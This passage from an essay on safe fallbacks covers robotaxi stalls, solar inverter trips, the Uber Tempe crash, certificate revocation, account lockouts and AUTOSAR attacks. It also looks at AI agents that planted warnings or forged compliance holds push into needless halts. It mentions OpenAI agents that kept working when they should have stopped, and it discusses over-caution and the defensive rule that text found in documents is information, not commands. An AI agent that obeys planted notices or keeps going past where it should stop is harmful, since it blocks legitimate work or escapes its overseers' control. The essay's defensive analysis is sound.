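Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to depots in waves. It also began updating the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This information should reduce needless requests. Pulling over makes the remaining halts less harmful, and would also help if someone switched off the traffic lights on purpose to cause gridlock.

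### Driverless cars in the way of emergency crews

Similar problems continued in 2026. In July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, in which NHTSA quotes the letter's main passages, describes some cars that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, and others that drove straight into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

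The letter therefore criticises both errors. Programming the cars to stop more readily might keep them out of some emergency scenes, but it would probably leave more of them in front of ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the letter as calling the inability to detect such situations and respond properly a "functional insufficiency". This diagnosis seems right, because a car that recognises these situations can get out of an ambulance's way or turn round before it reaches a fire scene.

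NHTSA said it would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions. It also promised to use its enforcement powers against developers who left significant safety problems unsolved, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the agency specified no penalties.

Other officials also asked for rules. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes a proposal later that month for federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Texas had acted before the letter, and EMS1's *Texas tightens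 robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes the state's new requirements for licences and emergency response plans.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars during an incident. No more cars may enter, and any car already inside must leave. A car that stops where it is when confused would break this rule, so the developer has to make sure the car can still drive out, perhaps with remote help. Officials also need to send their orders through a channel that outsiders can't use, because otherwise someone could clear a neighbourhood of taxis as a prank.

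### Solar plants that disconnected together

The power cut made hundreds of robotaxis uncertain at the same time. In 2016, a much shorter disturbance had the same effect on solar plants in southern California.

A solar plant feeds the grid through inverters, which turn the direct current from its panels into alternating current. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire spread towards an important group of power lines and caused 15 short circuits and similar faults in one day. After one of these, at 11:45 a.m., solar plants suddenly stopped supplying 1,178 megawatts. The fault had not cut any of them off. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the plants had stopped in response to what their inverters measured.

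The grid lost about 700 megawatts because inverters measured its frequency incorrectly. The fault briefly distorted the wave of alternating voltage, so the inverters calculated a frequency of 57 hertz or less, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. They were set to shut down after 10 milliseconds at that level, which is less than the 17 milliseconds of a single cycle. About another 450 megawatts was lost because inverters paused their output when the voltage dropped too low. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that shut down because of excess current.

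The reliability standard required generators to stay connected within a set range of frequencies. Outside that range, they could disconnect if they needed to protect their equipment, but many manufacturers thought they had to disconnect at once. NERC recommended a review to make the wording clearer.

Two-thirds of the lost output returned within about five minutes, and the grid's frequency recovered in about seven. But a bigger loss could have spread. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, and the frequency falls when supply drops. If enough inverters disconnect because they wrongly detect a low frequency, they can cause a real one, and other equipment may then correctly disconnect too.

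One solar plant that switches off for five minutes does almost no harm. This halt failed two of the conditions for a safe halt, because customers depended on the plants' output and many plants stopped at once. Once the grid operators knew what to look for, they counted 11 such events between August 2016 and May 2017. They may have missed others, because their monitoring system took a reading only about every four seconds and some inverters recover faster than that.

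Ride-through rules are meant to prevent this by requiring generators to stay connected through a disturbance. If voltage and frequency are close to normal, a generator must keep running indefinitely. If they are further from normal, it must stay connected for a set time, which may be only a fraction of a second. Beyond the outer limits, it may disconnect to avoid damage.

After the fire, NERC recommended that inverters wait before shutting down for low frequency, and that those that pause for abnormal voltage start restoring output within five seconds. It also proposed reviewing whether inverters should be allowed to pause at voltages where the standard prohibited disconnecting. National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages* mentions a recent federal order, No. 828, that requires renewable generators to be able to ride through disturbances.

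A delay works here because the real danger lasts longer than the false one. The grid's protective equipment cleared the fault in about 0.04 seconds and the distortion soon passed, whereas a real fall in the frequency of a whole grid develops over seconds and persists. An inverter that waits briefly can distinguish the two, and waiting does no damage if the equipment can withstand the disturbance.

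The problem continued after these first remedies. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, a report by WECC, the body responsible for the western grid's reliability, describes four similar disturbances in 2024. The largest removed 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power. These disturbances don't prove that the remedies failed, since the West had far more solar power by then and might have lost more without them.

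### A one-second wait before braking

Uber's self-driving test cars also used a delay to screen out false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

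| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | It saw an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it |
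| 1.2 | 43 | It saw a bicycle fully in the car's path and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 41 | The wait ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took the wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and did not use her earlier positions. It therefore failed to detect that she was crossing the road, even though it had been tracking her for more than four seconds.

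Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". The company told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the wait, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert her that the wait had begun. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late, so the car merely began to slow down.

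The speeds in the table allow a rough estimate of the wait's effect. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the wait began, and it covered about 61 of them before the wait ended. If it had immediately braked as hard as the software allowed, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph instead of 39. However, the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the impact speed would still have been between 30 and 35 mph. Removing the wait alone would have helped only a little, because Uber had designed several settings to avoid sudden braking.

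The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its operators. The NTSB accepted that a brief wait may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are common, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's original emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Volvo's simulations. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its cars.

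Uber's fallback in an emergency was to hand control to a person, which works only if the person is ready. The NTSB points out that people monitor automated systems very poorly and notice failures less often when failures are rare. An operator who had never needed to intervene on that road could easily stop looking. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

Waiting helped Uber's car far less than it helps an inverter. An inverter can usually survive a short disturbance, and the extra time shows whether the danger is real. The car used up most of its remaining distance while it waited.

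A needless hard stop on that road might have led a driver behind to hit the car. Apart from that risk, the stop would have met the conditions for a safe halt fairly well, because the car could have driven on within seconds. If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that a pedestrian is really there is above about one in 10,000. It would then brake needlessly quite often unless it became better at recognising people.

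Uber improved both sides of this trade-off after the crash. It gradually eliminated the wait and let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, which should help it predict where people are going. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and put a second operator back in the cars.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its AI agents kept working on a task when they should have stopped.

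### Robotaxis in a freeway construction zone

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways.

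The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the statement and Waymo's reply that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. It recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 earlier incidents involving closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the company suspended freeway rides in May and began restoring them on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The November incidents suggest the fix was incomplete.

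Stopping in a freeway lane would have been a poor alternative, because fast traffic might hit the car from behind. A car that notices the closure signs early enough can follow the diversion or take an earlier exit. The safest fallback therefore depends on how soon the car becomes unsure. A car that becomes unsure only among the cones has few good options, because it may block the workers' vehicles if it stops or hit someone if it continues.

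The freeway bar is a halt under doubt, ordered by a regulator. It meets the conditions for a safe halt much better than the stalled cars in San Francisco did. Waymo's cars still run on city streets, nobody is stranded, and keeping all of them off the freeways at once does no harm. The department can lift the bar when Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also restricted freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance.

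The bar on Waymo's freeway rides would do harm if people who would have taken those rides travel with more dangerous drivers instead. The amount of harm depends on how safe Waymo's cars are compared with human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference over so many miles, but Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads count as comparable.

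Even if the figure is right, it doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars are safe on freeways. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and suspended them the following May, so freeways probably account for a small share of the miles.

The figure also doesn't measure the harm that Waymo's cars do by stopping, because a patient who gets worse in a delayed ambulance isn't in an injury crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that made a similar contrast between the company's low rate of serious crashes and the new problems its cars cause for emergency crews. A city could reasonably welcome the cars while insisting that they not block fire engines.

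### Why incident lists can't show how often halting helps

To judge a halting rule, we need to know how many of its halts prevented harm. We can't learn this from lists of accidents because, like the reports of deliberate attacks, they leave out most events.

| | The danger was real | There was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The car stopped** | Harm prevented, usually with no report | A needless halt, likely to be reported only if it got in someone's way |
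| **The car carried on** | Often an accident, usually with a report | Normal driving, with no report |

Suppose two companies each report three collisions and 60 blocked roads in a year, and each company's cars made 100,000 cautious stops. If 500 of the first company's stops prevented a collision and none of the second's did, the first company's rule is very valuable and the second's is useless, but their incident lists look the same.

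Reporting requirements create another gap. The main federal list for automated vehicles comes from a crash-reporting order, according to a letter to NHTSA from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group. A stalled car that delays an ambulance without touching anything isn't a crash. Companies may also be slow to disclose such delays. At a state regulator's conference in January 2026, Waymo said only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" during the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Officials had the figure of nearly 1,600 stoppages by the city's hearing in March.

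A long record without accidents can also mislead. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. If a rule against sudden braking caused one death in 50,000 trips, the company could easily have used it for months without a death and concluded that it only made the ride smoother.

Some of the missing information would be fairly easy to collect. When a Waymo sends a confirmation request at a dark traffic signal, a staff member either approves the move or tells the car to wait. The checks may well prevent accidents if staff refuse one request in 20, but nearly all the waiting is needless if they refuse one in 100,000. The refusal rate would still overstate the benefit, because another driver might have braked in time, and it would leave out dangers that staff failed to notice.

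Engineers can also recreate a situation and change the car's response. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, did this for the Tempe crash by driving the same model of Volvo, with its original emergency braking switched on, towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. This shows that braking could have helped in one known emergency. To estimate how often halts prevent harm, a company would have to run similar tests, probably in simulation, on a random sample of all its halts, including the many that nobody complained about.

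## Engineering practice and written rules for choosing a fallback

Engineers usually have to choose a fallback before anyone knows how often its halts will prevent harm. They have found several ways to keep a system cautious while making false alarms harder to raise or less rewarding, but each leaves a weakness that an attacker could target.

### Requiring a second signal

A plant can have several sensors and shut down only when enough of them detect a hazard. Suppose that at each check, each sensor has a 10% chance of a false trip when there is no hazard and a 1% chance of missing a real one, and that the sensors err independently.

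If either of two sensors can shut the plant down, a false trip happens unless both stay quiet, so the probability is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A hazard goes undetected only if both sensors miss it, with probability 0.01² = 0.01%. If two of three sensors must agree before the plant shuts down, the probability of a false trip is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, and the same formula gives about 0.03% for a missed hazard. Adding the third sensor and requiring two to agree cuts false trips by a factor of nearly seven. It also triples missed hazards, but they remain much rarer than with a single sensor.

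An attacker who controls one sensor can make it signal danger all the time or never.

| Rule | False trips | Missed hazards | False trips if an attacker sets off one sensor | Missed hazards if an attacker blinds one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 19% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Both of two | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% | 2% |

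Under the two-of-three rule, an attacker who triggers one sensor needs only one of the other two to err. If sensor errors are independent from one check to the next, the attacker has an 88% chance of causing a shutdown within ten checks, so voting mostly delays a patient attacker. Operators can disconnect a sensor that keeps disagreeing with the others, but they then have to choose a rule for the remaining two.

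If one trick fools every sensor, as when a smoke machine sets off three smoke detectors, the false-trip rate is 100% under every rule in the table. Even without an attacker, if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as a badly written maintenance procedure, the two-of-three rule misses about 0.12% of hazards instead of 0.03%. Combining smoke, heat and camera detectors makes a shared failure less likely and forces an attacker to learn three tricks.

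Three copies of a planted notice count as one signal for an AI agent, because the same person could have written all of them. A second signal has to come from a source that person can't write to, which is why checking warnings against official records helped some of Xiao's agents.

### Web certificates

Designers can also change what the system checks. When you open your bank's website, your browser checks the site's certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank. A thief who steals the bank's private key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires. The bank can ask the authority to revoke the certificate early, but this helps only if browsers receive notice of the revocation.

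For years, many browsers used a protocol called OCSP to check with the authority online whether a certificate had been revoked, and their designers had to decide what to do if no answer came. According to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, these checks timed out about 15% of the time. A browser that required an answer would have rejected about one certificate in seven just because the check timed out, so browsers generally failed open and accepted the certificate.

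Thieves could easily exploit this. ImperialViolet (2012), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog, compared such revocation checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A later post, ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), points out that a thief has to intercept the victim's traffic to impersonate a site at all, and can usually block the check from the same position.

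Failing closed would have let attackers make many websites unreachable by overwhelming one authority's servers. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, was already answering some 340 billion requests a month at the start of 2025.

Langley's 2014 post also describes a case where failing open works well. Someone who emails you a malicious program signed with a stolen key usually can't intercept your internet traffic, so your computer's check will probably get through. Failing open is much less dangerous when the attacker can't cause the failure.

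Engineers avoided the dilemma by removing the browser's need for a live answer. One method is stapling, in which the website collects a recent signed statement from the authority and presents it with the certificate. A marker in the certificate can make the statement compulsory, so the browser doesn't have to contact anyone before rejecting a site that omits it. Very few website owners used the marker, and Let's Encrypt stopped accepting requests for it in May 2025.

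A browser can also keep its own list of revoked certificates. Chrome has done this for over a decade, but Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) estimates that Chrome's list covers about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Firefox now stores a compressed list of all revocations in the public certificate logs. It updates the list every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day, a thousandth of what the uncompressed lists would require.

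These local lists have made the online checks less necessary, and authorities have been shutting the checks down. Let's Encrypt switched its service off on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since each check revealed to the authority which website a user was visiting. Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) set 1 May 2026 as the date for removing its own support.

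The simplest method is to let certificates expire so quickly that revoking them hardly matters. Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt customer has been able to choose certificates that last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Most customers still use the default of 90 days, which is scheduled to fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028 (Helme, 2026, *The First Reduction in Their History*). The industry's maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029.

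| Method | How long a thief can use a stolen key | How an attacker could make browsers reject an honest site |
|---|---|---|
| Online check, fail open | Until the certificate expires, if the thief blocks the check | Blocking the check doesn't work |
| Online check, fail closed | Until earlier "still valid" answers expire, often about a week | Block the check for a moment |
| Compulsory stapling | Until an earlier statement expires, often about a week | Keep the site from getting a new statement for days |
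| Complete local list | Until the next update, or longer if the thief blocks updates | Blocking updates doesn't work |
| Six-day certificate | Up to six days | Keep the site from renewing for days |

Stapling and short lifetimes still fail closed, but an attacker has to keep up the attack for days, which gives the owner time to notice. That time is shrinking. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects the next generation of certificates, which should withstand quantum computers, to be limited to seven days. If a site renews such a certificate after four days, its staff have three days to fix a failed renewal, and perhaps only one working day if it fails at a weekend.

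APNIC's article argues that a 45-day lifetime is unlikely to improve security much, because thieves can do their damage within minutes of stealing a key. This is a fair objection to a 45-day lifetime and, to a lesser extent, to a six-day one.

Short lifetimes also don't help against someone who can keep getting new certificates. In autumn 2026, attackers compromised the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, altered the records that direct traffic to websites, and obtained unauthorised certificates for several Google sites. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), the issuing authorities seem to have done nothing wrong. Chrome blocked the certificates through its local list, which was useful here though far from complete.

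A company could treat approvals for its AI agents like short-lived certificates. Its approval register could issue a signed approval, valid until the end of the day, for sending a report. A notice planted in the file couldn't cancel the approval, and an attacker couldn't stop the agent by blocking its connection to the register when it was about to send the report. But if the compliance team withdrew the approval at noon, the agent might still send the report at three.

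### Locked accounts

Locking an account after a few wrong passwords prevents guessing, but strangers can use the lock against the owner. Glexia, a security company, reproduces an example from a catalogue of software weaknesses. eBay used to display the user name of an auction's highest bidder. In the final minutes, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that name and lock the leader out for a while. The rival could then win while the leader was unable to bid, which makes this a forced default.

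Designers have mostly moved towards limiting attempts instead of locking accounts quickly. NIST's guidelines on digital identity allow up to 100 consecutive failed attempts before a system has to disable the password or device. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have a 0.01% chance of success, so the higher limit reduces security only slightly. It mainly helps forgetful owners, because an attacker who wants to lock an account can still use a program to send a hundred wrong guesses in seconds.

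Slowing the attempts down works better than locking the account. If a website accepts one attempt every 30 seconds, an attacker gets about a million guesses a year, which have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding a random password of eight lowercase letters. But if the same limit covers both the owner and the attacker, the attacker can use every attempt and keep the owner out. The website therefore needs to count attempts from the owner's usual devices separately, and even then an owner with a new phone may have to wait.

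NIST's guidelines mention the risk that an attacker will lock an account's owner out, and allow extra measures against it. In a suggestion to ARIN, which assigns internet addresses in North America, a user called its lockout after five failed logins a "fairly trivial" way to deny service. The user proposed a higher limit, increasingly long waits and puzzles to stop automated programs.

A related NIST rule, *AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because attackers could otherwise use them to deny service. A time limit reduces the damage from vandalism, but the rival on eBay needed the lockout to last only a few minutes. Developers still build lockouts that attackers can abuse. In October 2026, *Overly Restrictive Account Lockout Mechanism*, a list of reported vulnerabilities, added a Dell product whose lockout a remote attacker can exploit without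 logging in.

### Safety mechanisms in car software

Locking an account is inconvenient, but a similar reaction in a car can be dangerous. Many of the small computers in cars run software built to AUTOSAR, a standard shared by manufacturers, which includes safety mechanisms that switch off a function or restart a computer when something seems wrong. Nasser, Ma and Lauzon (2017), in *Exploiting AUTOSAR Safety Mechanisms to Launch Security Attacks*, demonstrated two ways to trigger these mechanisms on purpose.

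*An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems* (Nasser, Ma and Muralidharan, 2017) describes both attacks in detail. In the first, the attacker floods the car's internal network with messages of the highest priority. Ordinary messages can't get through, so the computers waiting for them treat contact as lost and disable the functions that depend on those messages. When the researchers tried the flood on a radio-controlled model car, it became very difficult to steer. They expect that a real car with this safety mechanism would switch off the affected steering and driving functions.

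The second attack uses a security check to trigger a shutdown. The receiving computer checks a code in each message to confirm that the message is genuine, which takes time. Another mechanism monitors how long each task runs and can shut down the whole system if a task takes too long. The attacker sends a burst of messages with invalid codes. The computer rejects them all, but checking 22 took 1.04 milliseconds, over the 1-millisecond limit. The network could carry 27 such messages in each 10-millisecond cycle, so the attack was feasible.

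In both attacks, the attacker already has access to the car's internal network. The researchers chose the time limit themselves and used settings that made the checks slow, so the second attack might fail on a particular production car. That attack still shows that message authentication, which would have stopped the false signals on the Polish railways, may not prevent an induced halt if the checks use up a limited resource.

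To find other weak points, Nasser and colleagues ask whether someone can trigger each mechanism over the network and whether its response disables a safety function. If both are true, they recommend a defence where one exists, and otherwise detailed logs so that investigators can distinguish an attack from a fault. They also point out that restarting a computer is sensible if it may contain malware, but a sudden restart could cut off the power steering.

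### Backup controllers

A backup controller can keep the steering working when the main software has become unreliable. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It combines a sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified thoroughly. A third program, also simple, monitors the machine and hands control to the backup before it's too late for the backup to recover. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller is based on the control laws of the older 747.

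Suppose a delivery robot travels at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.4 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch to the backup when an obstacle comes within 4.4 metres. The backup brakes and then creeps along a marked path at walking pace. If an attacker confuses the main software with a strange sign, the robot can keep making deliveries slowly instead of blocking the pavement.

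The switch to the backup depends on the robot's position and speed, not on the main software's confidence, so an attacker can't trigger it by lowering that confidence but can by faking an obstacle. If the monitor and the backup use the same sensors as the main software, fooling those sensors defeats all three. The backup also needs its own protection against intruders, because an attacker may otherwise force a switch to exploit the backup, as with spacecraft in safe mode.

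Some tasks also have no simple safe controller. Engineers can verify a program that keeps an aircraft level, but a car in a freeway construction zone needs judgement that a simple program lacks. Office work is often easier. If a notice confuses an agent that is about to publish a report, a short conventional program could look the report up in the approval register and publish it if its status is "final". An attacker would then have to alter the register.

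### Gathering evidence before deferring

When no backup can do the job, an agent can look for the evidence it lacks before it gives up. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, propose a program that screens an agent's proposed actions. The program lists the situations the agent might be in, given the evidence so far, and allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them. Otherwise, it runs the harmless check most likely to rule out the situations in which the action would be unsafe. It defers only when no check seems worthwhile or it has used up its budget.

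In one example, a user asks an agent to delete temporary files and email a note about it. An old record describes a folder as disposable and gives an address for the note. Since then, colleagues may have started using the folder for shared results, or someone may have planted the address. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not reveal either problem. Checking who owns the folder would settle whether it is still disposable, and looking up the address in a directory would settle whether it is genuine.

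The program scores each possible situation by how badly it fits the evidence, discards those that score above a cut-off, and lists the rest. Designers set the cut-off using past cases in which they know the true situation, choosing a value that keeps it on the list in about 95% of them. With 2,000 cases, the cut-off is the 1,901st smallest of the true situations' scores. If the agent takes only actions that are safe in every listed situation, it can act unsafely only when the true situation is missing from the list, which will happen at most 5% of the time if new cases resemble the old ones.

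Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator. An agent that trusted the most plausible situation acted unsafely in 41.2% of cases. With the program but no checks, the rate fell to 2.5%, but the agent deferred in 52.8% of cases. One check cut deferrals to 2.4% and left unsafe actions almost unchanged at 2.6%. With two checks, the agent never had to defer.

A real office would probably see much worse results than these. In the simulator, each case had only three to six possible situations, every check gave a correct answer, and the true situation was always among those the program considered. When the researchers left out the true situation in a tenth of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

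They didn't test attackers who adapt to the program. Such an attacker would try to suggest a plausible danger that no available check can rule out. One is enough to stop the agent, because the action has to be safe in every situation on the list. The 5% guarantee might also fail, since an attacker's cases needn't resemble past ones. Even so, each check a company adds removes some of the doubts an attacker could exploit.

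### Charging whoever causes the stall

Some systems make a stall expensive for whoever causes it. In Ethereum, a blockchain that processes payments and other transactions, participants called validators put down deposits and vote on transactions, which become final only when validators with at least two-thirds of the deposits vote for them. Without a further rule, anyone who controlled more than a third of the deposits could prevent finality indefinitely by not voting.

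Ethereum's inactivity leak removes that power. If more than four 6.4-minute voting rounds pass without finality, silent validators start to lose their deposits at a growing rate. In the t-th round of the leak, a silent validator loses about t/2²⁴ of what it has left, so after t rounds about e^(−t²/2²⁵) of its deposit remains.

Suppose validators with 40% of the deposits go silent. Once they have lost a quarter of their money, their share shrinks to 30% of the original deposits, and the other 60% makes up two-thirds of what remains. Solving e^(−t²/2²⁵) = 0.75 gives t ≈ 3,107 rounds, or about two weeks. Finality then resumes without the silent validators. Validators who keep voting don't lose their deposits to the leak, although they earn less than usual while it lasts.

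The leak penalizes saboteurs and people with a power cut equally. It ran briefly in May 2023, after software problems stopped many validators from voting, and penalized people who had done nothing wrong. An attacker who can knock other people's validators offline can make the victims lose part of their deposits. If a network failure split the validators into two groups for long enough, each group would drain the other's deposits on its own copy of the records, and the two groups could end up with different final histories.

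The warehouse described earlier could likewise require a deposit of 16 with every alarm and return it if the hazard is real. A fake alarm would then cost the rival 5 + 16 = 21, slightly more than the 20 it gains, as long as the warehouse identifies every fake. But a worker who is 30% sure of a hazard would lose 11.2 on average by reporting it and might keep quiet, when the warehouse would much rather know about a 30% chance of losing 1,000. Deposits are therefore a poor fit for emergency signals and more suitable for systems like Ethereum, whose participants earn money by taking part and have agreed to the penalties in advance.

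### What the written rules cover

Rules for AI systems deal with stopping in some detail, but they contain much less about people who cause a stop on purpose.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must, where appropriate, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what that means for each system. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests achieving this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". That wording allows a system either to stop or to switch to a simpler controller.

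Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Stopping a system alters its performance, so the requirement arguably covers induced halts. The attacks the article lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but not triggering a system's safety procedure at the wrong moment. Neither article requires providers to estimate how easily an outsider could trigger a stop.

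Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company's models should think and behave. It treats over-caution as a real problem and rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. A few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to build weapons of mass destruction, take priority over everything else. Claude can always comply with them by refusing, though the constitution adds that refusing may still be wrong for other reasons. For long tasks, it advises Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting for a person, such as making its choices easy to reverse, and to take particular care before a destructive step.

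Several passages of the constitution bear on induced doubt. It tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not commands, and to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. Both rules would help against a forged compliance hold. But the constitution also tells Claude to scrutinise requests to relax its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. This is sensible in a conversation, where a person who asks for more caution usually restricts only their own answers. It is riskier when an agent works for many people, because a forger can present a halt as a request for caution.

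OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, treats planted text similarly. The December 2025 version gives instructions in files, web pages and tool outputs no authority unless someone with authority has delegated it. The assistant should weigh the disruption of asking the user a question against the harm of guessing wrong, and should take more care with actions that are hard to undo. A highly independent agent also needs a time or condition at which it must stop unless someone renews its permission. Like a short-lived certificate, this limits how long a mistake can continue, but it gives an attacker a reason to interfere with the renewal.

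Both companies' documents deal better with false commands than with false facts. "Do not publish this report" is an instruction, and an agent can ignore it if its author has no authority. "This report is under a compliance hold" is a statement that the agent may take into account, and neither document gives a procedure for checking whether it is true. The documents also guide only the model, so a separate safety filter can still cut off a reply, as it did in Cohen's malware tests.

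NIST's password rules deal with halts caused by an attacker more directly than any of these documents. They cover attackers who want to lock out an account's owner, explain how the limit of 100 wrong attempts balances the risk of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account, and allow measures that keep the owner's access open. Rules for passwords are easier to write because the system can count wrong attempts exactly, while an AI agent has to judge how much doubt a document should create. But a rule for AI agents could still require developers to measure how often planted warnings stop legitimate work, and to report this alongside how often the agent stops for a real danger.
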